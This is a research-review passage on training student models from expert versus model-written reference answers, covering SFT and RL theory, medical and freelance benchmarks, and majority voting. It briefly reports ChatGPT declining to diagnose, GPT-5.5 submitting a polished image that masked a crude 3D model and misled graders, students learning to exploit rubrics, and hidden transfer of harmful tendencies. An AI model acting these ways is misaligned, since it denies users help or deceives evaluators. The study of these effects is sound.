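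All these tasks have answers that a program can check, and they mainly teach a student how to set out its working. The follow-up by Ren and colleagues gives some direct evidence of this. GPT-4 got 17.5% of one set of 1,000 algebra problems wrong, but removing those answers changed Llama 3's accuracy only from 50.4% to 50.1%. Advice about warfarin is different, because the student must already know the alcohol limit or take it from the answer, and cannot work it out from a clearer explanation. A source model's advantage in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that its answers would be better than a pharmacist's for training a student model to give medical advice.

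### Doctors' replies and law questions

In an early medical experiment, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared doctors and ChatGPT more directly. *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* describes how they trained a Chinese medical chatbot on responses from both. They argued that the two sources have complementary faults. Doctors ask about symptoms and make a diagnosis, but their online replies are short and sometimes incoherent. ChatGPT writes long, orderly answers, but it tends to list possibilities without asking questions, and it tends to decline to diagnose.

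Zhang and colleagues trained one student only on the doctors' data and another only on ChatGPT's to see what each source contributed. In the examples they describe, the first student asked clarifying questions, as a doctor would, but its replies were brief and poorly organised. The second, which they compare to a friend who is not a doctor, gave detailed, well-organised suggestions without reaching a diagnosis.

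This comparison shows how clearly a student can take on an author's way of answering, but not which student gave safer advice, because Zhang and colleagues reported no scores for the pair. The two datasets also contained different questions, so the students' training differed in more than who wrote the answers. A language model had already polished some of the doctors' replies, so the first student was not trained purely on doctors' writing.

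The follow-up by Ren and colleagues includes multiple-choice questions from a professional-law test. Llama 3 averaged 32.8% over three runs after training on the correct letters alone, and 24.7% after training on GPT-4o's explained answers, even though GPT-4o had the correct letter in its prompt. Mistral and Qwen2.5 also scored higher after training on the letters alone, but by about a point or less.

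Llama 3 scored only 14.4% on GSM8K after training on the bare answers from a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 77.6% after training on GPT-4o's explained answers to the same questions. A lawyer's written advice, unlike an answer key, includes explanations that might prevent this loss, but these experiments didn't include any such advice.

### Mixing human and model answers

A developer with some expert answers can combine them with a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues trained their final model on about 96,000 questions and conversations answered by doctors, 130,000 answered by ChatGPT, and general chat data. In the ChatGPT conversations, one copy of ChatGPT played the patient and another played the doctor, using real cases and their diagnoses.

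The mixture did not automatically combine the strengths of both sources. In the paper's example, the student trained on it by SFT still asked the patient no questions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's data had dominated. They then added reinforcement learning, using a reward model built from the scores of an LLM judge that had the real doctor's diagnosis as a reference. After this step, the student asked follow-up questions.

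Physicians who compared the finished model with ChatGPT preferred it on 52% of 100 single questions and in 58% of 50 longer consultations. Both results are close enough to 50% that chance could explain them. The physicians preferred GPT-4 to the finished model on 89.5% of the single questions. Zhang and colleagues do not report physicians' ratings for student models trained on only one source, so the effect of mixing sources remains unclear.

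Ren and colleagues (2024) also tested a simpler mixture, which used Mistral's own answer when its final result was correct and the human answer otherwise. Compared with training on human answers alone, this raised accuracy from 43.4% to 49.1% on GSM8K and from 20.6% to 22.7% on algebra, but lowered it from 68.0% to 57.8% on ECQA. Many of Mistral's ECQA answers had picked the right choice for bad reasons. Because the filter checked only the final choice, it kept these answers, and the student then trained on their poor reasoning. The same kind of check would accept an answer that gives the right alcohol limit for someone taking warfarin but explains it falsely.

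### Rewriting expert answers

Rewriting keeps the expert's content but puts it into language that suits the student. In the 2025 follow-up, training on rewritten answers usually gave results between those from human answers and those from the source model's own answers. Llama 3 reached 68.5% on GSM8K with the human solutions, 74.4% when GPT-4o had restated them, and 81.2% with GPT-4o's own solutions. When Du and colleagues had a model edit the volunteers' final solutions, the student's score rose from 4.5% to 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the editing prompt, still far below the 19.3% it reached with QwQ's solutions.

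Mendes and colleagues used a more elaborate rewriting method for problems too hard for the student to solve. A frozen copy of the student is given the expert's solution and writes a full derivation as if solving the problem for the first time. These derivations are about four times as long as the expert's solutions. But because the copy is given the result in advance, it sometimes writes an unjustified step to reach it, and ordinary SFT would teach the student to do the same.

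To discourage this, a second frozen copy receives only the intermediate results from the expert's solution, with the reasoning removed. It therefore tends to jump from one result to the next. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_t \Big( D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{partial}}) \Big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ, $\pi_{\text{full}}$ is the copy with the whole solution and $\pi_{\text{partial}}$ is the copy with only the results. The first term pulls the student towards complete derivations. The second pushes it away from unexplained jumps, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.1.

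Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.3% of 60 recent contest problems at least once in 128 attempts, up from 51.7%. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly, from 9.8% to 8.8%. The gain is useful when a program can pick out the correct attempt, but not when a user gets only one answer, such as a patient asking about warfarin.

The expert's reasoning did contribute, because SFT left the student worse than before training when it was given only the final answer and had to work out its own reasoning. Mendes and colleagues also trained a student on answers from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Over many attempts, it solved a similar share of problems to the student trained on rewritten expert solutions. A strong source model could therefore replace those solutions in that comparison, although the rewriting method is mainly meant for problems that no available model can solve.

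Mendes and colleagues also tried the method on HealthBench, using 1,529 training examples that each included an expert answer and a grading rubric. The student's total score on the benchmark's hard questions was 0.16 both before and after training, so the improvement in mathematics did not carry over to health advice in this small test. The student's score for context awareness rose from 0.00 to 0.09, while its score for following instructions fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

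A student can also write only the reasoning and keep the expert's decision. *Weasel* (2026) trains models to operate websites from records of expert actions. It reports that reasoning written by another model or by annotators can make training unstable and leave a reasoning model worse than before. It therefore gives the student the correct action and has the student write a reason in its own style. A medical version could keep the alcohol limit fixed and let the student write the explanation, though the explanation could still be wrong.

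Rewriting is less reliable when the expert's reasoning is hard to check. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which trains models to recover a formula from a picture of a physical field, started with 1,500 carefully prepared explanations. The researchers tried to produce more by having models imitate or rewrite them for similar cases, but the new explanations contained invented visual cues and gaps in reasoning that were hard to filter out. Ren and colleagues could discard most bad rewrites on GSM8K by comparing one final number, but checking a rewritten answer about warfarin would require comparing every dose, definition and warning with the expert's original.

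## Studies in which graders compare expert and model answers

In grading studies, an expert and a model answer the same question, and a grader scores both answers or picks the better one. These studies don't train a model on the answers, so they show only how accurate, complete and useful the answers are to the person who asked. This evidence matters most in subjects like medicine, where few training experiments have compared expert answers with model answers.

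A better answer is not always better to train on. In Du and colleagues' study, a student model learned more from model-written solutions with wrong final answers than from solutions written by skilled volunteers. Chang and colleagues' student model learned almost nothing from Gemini 2.5 Pro's long references, even though Gemini topped a public ranking. Graders judge whether a single answer serves its reader, but a student model trains on thousands of answers and picks up whatever recurs in them, including their length and any frequent refusals.

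### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. The test has 525 conversations between clinicians and a model, each ending where the model should reply next. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and GPT-5.4 grades the reply against it. The scoring also adjusts for length, since a long reply can bias an automated grader.

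The cases cover consultations, medical writing and research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians wrote replies too, with unlimited time and access to the web. These were the scores at release, out of 100:

| Author of the replies | Score | Lead over physicians |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (runs on GPT-5.4) | 59.0 | +15.3 |
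| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 15 points higher than the physicians, but GPT-5.4 alone scored only 4.4 points higher, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with them. A developer who wants thousands of reference answers would normally send the questions straight to a model, so GPT-5.4's score of 48.1 is more relevant. The clinical version can search medical literature and cite what it finds, which may explain some of its 11-point lead over GPT-5.4. A student model trained on its answers, but without the search tool, could learn to write citations it cannot look up.

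A correct three-sentence reply can miss many of the points on a rubric, so the physicians' score of 43.7 does not mean that more than half of what they wrote was wrong. The length adjustment reduces the advantage of long replies but may not fully make up for the points that a short reply leaves out.

### Hard cases and OpenAI's own grader

About a third of the cases come from red teaming, in which physicians looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also gave the hardest conversations 3.5 times their natural share. These choices probably lowered the models' scores more than the physicians', because nobody looked for questions that physicians answer badly. The models' lead could therefore be larger on ordinary questions.

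OpenAI's role in the test is a reason to doubt the lead. The company built the benchmark, chose the cases and supplied the grader, so GPT-5.4 graded its own replies as well as everyone else's. Krumdick and colleagues found that model judges favour their own answers, though a detailed rubric leaves less room for this. There is also some evidence, from an earlier grader and an earlier test, that models can apply a rubric well. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that on the original HealthBench, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched doctors' about as often as doctors' matched each other's.

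OpenAI's models may also be better prepared than physicians for scoring by rubric. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company, and that their feedback is turned into rubrics and other criteria for its researchers. A model improved against such criteria has an advantage on a test scored by rubric, as Gunjal and colleagues' rubric-trained models did. The physicians who wrote replies had probably never practised writing answers to be scored this way.

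An independent collaboration of medical AI researchers has since run the test on newer models. For *InclusionMed* (2026), they gave each of 22 models every case eight times, again with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and published scores by type of work for ten of the models. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 61.4 on research and teaching to 91.2 on managing health services. Every case belongs to exactly one of the five types, so the model's overall score must be at least 61.4, which is higher than ChatGPT for Clinicians scored in April. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists an overall score of 66.0 for Claude Fable 5.

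The collaboration did not test physicians again, so any comparison with them still depends on OpenAI's figure of 43.7. Not every recent model scores far above that figure. Qwen3.8 Max scored 34.3 on planning treatment, 38.8 on research and teaching, and 47.9 on assessment and diagnosis, so its overall score is probably close to the physicians'.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the ten models in all six medical specialties that *InclusionMed* lists for OpenAI's test. But it completed only 46% of cases on PhysicianBench, against 62% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 61% for Claude Opus 5.5. Other researchers built PhysicianBench, in which a model carries out a physician's instructions inside a simulated patient-record system. Working in a record system is a different skill from writing a reply, so the reversal does not prove that OpenAI's test favours OpenAI's models. Still, a developer should not choose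 a source model based on OpenAI's test alone.

### Human graders who do not know the author

Human experts can grade the answers instead, ideally without knowing who wrote each one, because their opinion of chatbots could bias the grades. The two pharmacists who graded the warfarin answers for Khan and colleagues were blinded in this way, and preferred the expert-written answer to the chatbots' answers, which were slightly less precise.

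This is the opposite of the ranking on HealthBench Professional. The chatbots' word limit may partly explain the difference, since it left them little room to earn credit for including more information. The models were also older than those in OpenAI's test. Two graders and one question are far too few to settle whether pharmacists write better advice than models, but the example shows the kind of fault a blinded expert can find in a short answer that seems acceptable.

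Blinding is also hard to do well. In Zhang and colleagues' data, doctors and ChatGPT wrote so differently that a grader who had seen many replies from both could often guess the author, and any prejudice would then affect the grades again. Asking experts and models for the same length and layout would help, but both would write less naturally.

### Finished projects

Models do worse against professionals when they have to deliver a finished project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis, mostly from people who had already sold the work to a client. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars.

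Three human graders compare the model's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's as at least equally good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on 41.3% of projects, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

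A reader can judge most of a written answer from the page, but a project may consist of a floor plan, several furniture layouts and a set of realistic images, which all have to open, follow the brief and show the same room. One bad file can make the whole delivery useless. In the 2025 tests, 35.7% of the models' deliveries were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and the architectural work included a house that looked different from one view to the next.

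So the 41.3% is a poor estimate of how often a model's written answer would match an expert's. Even in 2025, models sometimes equalled professionals at tasks such as report writing. Mazeika and colleagues also point to GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search, on which models were already close to human level. The index leaves out work that requires contact with the client, which would exclude most counselling and much of medicine and law.

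Still, the index is a useful check on the view that models now outperform professionals in general, as is a smaller test by the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

For the index, Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to a single overall judgement. A rubric used for training would have the same flaw, and a student model could learn to exploit it.

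Replacing the human graders with a model did not work either. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The team adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched the human graders'. It then passed far too many projects from two newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

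One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a grader could be misled. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Only a grader who opened the 3D file would notice. Graders can miss faults in written answers in the same way, for instance if they don't look up a confidently presented citation.

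The human grading has weaknesses of its own. The graders know which work is the professional's, so it isn't blind, and they spend about 11 minutes on a project that took a person many hours. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. But nearly every project failed in 2025, and that alone produces high agreement. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on

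$$0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 0.951,$$

or about 95% of them. Now that the best model passes on two projects in five, agreement would have to be measured afresh to show how reliable the verdicts are. When the graders had to say which of two models' deliveries was better, or call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

### When experts disagree

All of these studies treat an expert's work or rubric as the standard. In subjects that call for judgement, another expert might have set a different standard. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three were language-processing researchers and six worked in the IT industry.

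The team tested how well a small Llama model could predict each expert's scores. Without any examples, it matched one expert's scores exactly 33.8% of the time and another's only 2.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on a few of an expert's own scores usually helped, and raised exact matches with the second expert to 29.1%. The model predicted scores much better for technical validity, which an expert can assess largely from the proposal, than for innovativeness, which depends on knowing what else exists and on what the expert values.

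Experts also changed many of their own scores when they rated some of the proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so they could come from as few as eight scores, and the exact rates mean little. A one-point change is small, but it could easily reverse a preference between two answers of similar quality.

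Lin and colleagues adjusted the model using each expert's professional background, then repeated this with the expert's written criteria added. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described how they thought they judged rather than how they did. The method of adjusting the model may also explain the result, since the team tried only one method on one model. Even so, a developer who builds a rubric from an expert's explanation should check that it ranks answers as the expert would.

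Assessing medical advice is less subjective than assessing the prospects of a business idea, but it leaves some room for judgement. A more cautious cardiologist than the one in Khan and colleagues' study might prefer DeepSeek's stricter alcohol limit for patients on warfarin, but no cardiologist would accept five drinks a day. A developer could ask several experts to answer a sample of the questions and count advice as an error only if all of them reject it.

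Physicians may have lost some of their points on HealthBench Professional for a similar reason. A physician's reply loses points whenever the rubric's writer would have stressed something else. Models lose points this way too, but they tend to cover many possibilities, so they are more likely to include whatever a particular writer had in mind.

### Errors that averages hide

Suppose an expert's replies score 44 on each of 1,000 questions. A model's replies score 59 on 990 of them and 0 on the other ten, where they describe five drinks a day as safe for patients on warfarin. The ten dangerous replies lower the model's average by 0.6 points to 58.4, which is still more than 14 points above the expert's.

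Real results also show differences that an average would hide. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would be a tempting source model, since its output costs about a fortieth as much as GPT-6 Astra's. *InclusionMed* reports that it scored 59.5 on HealthBench Professional's questions of medical understanding, against 63.7 for GPT-6 Astra, but only 21.0 on safety and ethics, against 62.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Claude Opus 5.5 at communicating with patients (78.3 versus 69.8) but much worse on safety and ethics (36.4 versus 58.9). Someone who judged DeepSeek and Kimi only by how well they explain things would miss their low scores on safety and ethics.

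Partial credit also hides errors. PhysicianBench breaks its 100 cases into 670 checkpoints, such as finding the right test result or entering an order. Judging by the failure rates in *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Astra passed about 87% of the checkpoints, but it got every checkpoint right in only 46% of the cases. A rubric that awarded points for each step would make the same work look much safer than one that required every step to be right.

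Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors try it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work. The Decoder reports that they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that they did not. The percentage doesn't show whether those 28 were slightly out of date or could have killed someone. At the same rate, a set of 60,000 reference answers, the number Shi and colleagues bought from DeepSeek, would include about 240 such responses, and SFT would train the student to reproduce them.

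## What theory predicts when the reference answer is wrong

Suppose a source model gives the right alcohol limit for warfarin in 70% of its answers and five drinks a day in the other 30%. In theory, SFT on those answers produces a student that makes the mistake in 30% of its answers, while a reward for agreeing with the reference produces one that never makes it. But if most of the source's answers had the mistake, the same reward would produce a student that always makes it. These results rest on assumptions that real training only partly meets.

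### What SFT converges to

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the student does. Added up over its tokens, the SFT loss for one answer is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The average over the source's answers is

$$-\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log P(y \mid x)}_{H(P)} + \underbrace{\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta)}.$$

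The right-hand side only adds and subtracts the same term. $H(P)$ is the entropy of the source's answers, which measures how varied they are, and training the student cannot change it. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the divergence between source and student, is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the student gives every answer, including the wrong ones, as often as the source does.

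In the warfarin example, a student that copies the 70/30 split has a loss of 0.61. A student that gives the right limit 99% of the time has a loss of 1.39, because the logarithm heavily penalises the 1% probability it assigns to the wrong limit. SFT would therefore train this better student to give the wrong limit more often.

The result assumes an unlimited supply of the source's answers, a student flexible enough to reproduce their distribution, and training that reaches the minimum loss. It also covers only the answers, though a student can acquire traits of its source that aren't visible in the text.

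The developer can still change the split after training by lowering the sampling temperature. A temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\tau = 0.2$, the 70/30 student gives the right limit 98.6% of the time. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a student can outperform its source in this way if the source is correct apart from random errors. It also covers students trained on several sources, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) summarizes the condition for that case as uncorrelated errors. If 60% of the source's answers contained the same mistake, sampling at $\tau = 0.2$ would raise the student's error rate to 88%.

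### What a reward for agreement converges to

Now suppose the student earns 1 when its limit matches the reference and 0 when it does not. If it gives the right limit with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

Copying the source's split of answers scores 0.58, while always giving the right limit scores 0.70. The highest-scoring strategy is to always give the most common reference answer, whether or not it is true.

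| Reference answers | Student after SFT | Student that maximises agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 30% with one shared error | Right 70% of the time | Always right |
| 40% right, 60% with one shared error | Right 40% of the time | Always wrong |
| 40% right, 60% spread evenly over six errors | Right 40% of the time | Always right |

In the last row, most references are wrong, but each particular error appears only 10% of the time, so the right answer still receives the most reward. Training a model to agree with the references suppresses scattered errors like these but reinforces systematic ones.

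A rare error can still be systematic. If the source is wrong only when a patient asks about spirits, the student can distinguish those questions from others and learn the mistake only for them. The calculation also assumes that the reward checks the limit itself. RefAlign's BERTScore reward does this only roughly, because it scores the whole answer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a student gets to these end points under GRPO. Let $w$ be the student's probability of a wrong answer. Under their simplest model,

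$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\, w^2 (1 - w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the spread of the rewards. $J$ is the rate at which right answers earn the reward minus the rate at which wrong ones do. In the table's first row $J$ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so wrong answers die out. In the second it is −0.2, so they take over. As long as $J$ stays positive, errors in the reward slow learning without changing where it ends. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards for a Python task, accuracy on new problems rose with a positive $J$ and fell with a negative one.

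The theoretical model leaves out two things. First, if the student never writes the right answer, training cannot reinforce it. Second, each prompt usually has one fixed reference, so a wrong reference is wrong every time the student practises on that prompt. References for other prompts can correct the error only if the student generalises from similar prompts.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested wrong references that stayed fixed during training in mathematics. Earlier studies had reported that students learned almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang checked one such set and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were correct. After removing these, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, with wrong answers the same model had written. Its accuracy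 was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on correct references, and no better than when the reward only checked the answer's format.

A negative $J$ predicts that the student's accuracy will collapse to zero. It did not, probably because the wrong answers differed from problem to problem, so the student could not learn a single mistake to repeat on the test. But with half the references wrong, accuracy on one benchmark was still more than 3% below the clean result. Rad and colleagues' model predicts a delay in this case rather than a lasting loss, but Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement in their main runs after three passes through the data.

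References written by people can do similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular dataset of database queries and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models scored 5% to 12% lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected versions.

### Voting among several source models

A developer can ask three source models the same question and keep the majority answer as the reference. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is

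$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

The majority is therefore wrong at most 2.8% of the time. The rate is lower if two wrong models sometimes give different answers, since they then form no majority. If all three models always make the same mistakes, voting leaves the error rate at 10%.

Partial overlap in the models' errors removes much of the benefit of a majority vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives a formula for this case, and with a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, the majority's error rate is 8.8%. In the paper's data, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted share prices. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right only 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model.

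*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when models' errors are correlated, the majority's error rate levels off above zero as more models vote.

The developer also has to take the vote before SFT. If the training set includes all three models' answers without a vote, the student learns the average of their distributions and has their average error rate. Rewarding the student for agreeing with the mixed answers would instead make voting part of training.

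*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistake. It uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and one from 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first collection and 42% in the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

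Models from the same company shared more errors, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after allowing for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If a developer picks the three best models available, their votes may therefore be less independent than the choice of companies suggests.

Shared errors also inflated the scores of less accurate models when Kim and colleagues used a more accurate model's answers as the answer key. The weaker models got credit for mistakes they shared with that model.

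These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often both are wrong at once, which the majority calculation also needs. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models had apparently answered wrongly and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. Multiple-choice tests also tend to offer one especially tempting wrong option. In a written answer about warfarin, two models could be wrong in many more ways, so their errors might match less often.

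A test on a specialist subject gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

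Choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how similarly 38 models produce text by measuring how well their outputs compressed together. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than groups of equal ability.

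### When a correct answer teaches guessing

A correct reference answer can also do harm. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to use facts it already has. The Decoder's account of the talk gives the example of a training question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Training on the answer "Solo" teaches the student to recall the title if it learned about the film in pretraining, but to guess a plausible title if it didn't.

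Schulman applied the argument to students like Alpaca, which learn from the answers of a more knowledgeable model. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added the opposite case, in which the source answers "I don't know" to a question the student could answer correctly, and the student learns to withhold the answer. The argument applies equally to experts, since a pharmacist also has knowledge that the student lacks and cannot tell what the student is missing.

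Goldberg's remedy was to let the student write its own answer and have a second model compare it with the human one, much as later similarity rewards and reference-based judges do. Made-up answers would usually fail the comparison. But a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else gives "I don't know" no advantage over a wrong guess. If a wrong answer instead scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the student is more than 50% likely to be right. Goldberg suggested a similar reward but warned that it is hard to get right.

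Readers of the post objected that training which updates all of a student's parameters could simply teach it the new fact. They also argued that InstructGPT's SFT models made things up less often than the original GPT-3, so SFT did not seem to make the problem worse overall.

### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with short factual questions. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and labelled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

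The student learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and each one it learned slightly lowered its accuracy on other questions. When trained only on unknown facts, it answered 37.5% of test questions correctly if training stopped at the best point and 25.8% if training continued until it had learned the whole set. Between those two points, accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts from a mixed set made almost no difference, because the student had learned few of them by then.

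Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a different explanation for the lost accuracy. They taught a student model about invented places in real countries, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. After a million new facts, the student's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. If the harm came from learning to assert unknown things, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy equally. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

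That suggests penalizing the student for moving away from a copy of itself frozen early in fine-tuning. Adding this penalty cut the loss on known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the student learned nearly as many new facts. On the Alpaca data, whose answers came from a source model, the penalty cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 without reducing quality on AlpacaEval.

But Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions the student could answer before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions the student could never answer, where the right response is to admit ignorance. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this argument in *Stick to What You Know*. They split each training answer into claims, questioned the student about each claim before fine-tuning, and had another model rewrite the answer without the claims the student could not recall.

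They then asked the student for biographies of 500 people. With the original answers, 36% of the student's claims were supported by Wikipedia, and it declined only 4 requests. With the rewritten answers, 56% were supported, but it declined 252 requests. Users would get fewer false statements but also much less information, since the total number of supported claims fell by about half.

Some rewritten training answers were refusals, which could explain the result without Schulman's argument. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept the same 302 refusals in every training set and varied only the other answers. The student declined 214 biographies when those answers contained only facts it had already learned, but only 13 when half the facts were new to it. This is good evidence for Schulman's account, although it comes from one small model.

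### When a student can exceed its source

According to the SFT derivation, a fully trained student matches its source, but in practice students sometimes do better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. Their explanation is that the strong model has already learned the task in pretraining, and the labels only need to show it which task to perform. It should then be able to disagree with the weak model where the weak model is wrong. To encourage this, they added a loss term that favours the strong model's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the label.

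This doesn't contradict the derivation, which describes a student that has fitted its source perfectly. A student trained for less time on fewer examples may learn the general rule before the exceptions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from its error bounds that the weak model has to be reasonably good and that the strong one must not train on its labels for too long. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) says a student can gain both by correcting wrong labels and by extending what it learns to cases that the labels did not cover.

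Burns and colleagues worked with classification and reward models, where the supervisor supplies a label rather than a written answer. Their students did noticeably worse with weak labels than with human ones. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, studied models that write answers and found no such gap. They trained a tiny model, OPT-125M, on human preferences between pairs of answers, then had it choose between answers in new pairs. They used DPO to train students with up to 13 billion parameters on its choices. A separate reward model scored these students about as high as students trained on human choices, or higher.

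The tiny model chose the same answer as the human only 60.6% of the time. Where they differed, the reward model scored the tiny model's choice higher in 44.3% of cases, which means many of its apparent errors were close calls or mistakes by the crowd workers. Tao and Li also trained a student only on pairs where the tiny model had contradicted the human choice, and it improved about two-thirds as much as with the full set. However, they measured that improvement from a student with no fine-tuning, and every trained student first went through SFT on the chosen answers, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to hold a conversation.

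A weak model can choose between two existing answers without knowing enough to write either of them. We can therefore infer little from Tao and Li's result about reference answers, where a weak source supplies the facts itself. A student that learned the usual alcohol limit for warfarin in pretraining may keep it despite a few references that allow five drinks, but a student that never learned the limit has no prior knowledge to counter those references.

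## Experiments that trace traits from the source model to the student

Students copy a source model's format and tone quickly but its facts slowly, and they can also pick up its social biases. A careful reader could find most of these traits in the answers before training. But experiments since 2025 have shown that a student can also acquire a preference, or even a tendency to give harmful answers, from text that shows no sign of it. Filtering the answers does little to prevent this. The effect is strongest when the source and the student began as the same model, and nearly all the evidence comes from traits that researchers deliberately gave the source.

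### Style and facts in the first imitation models

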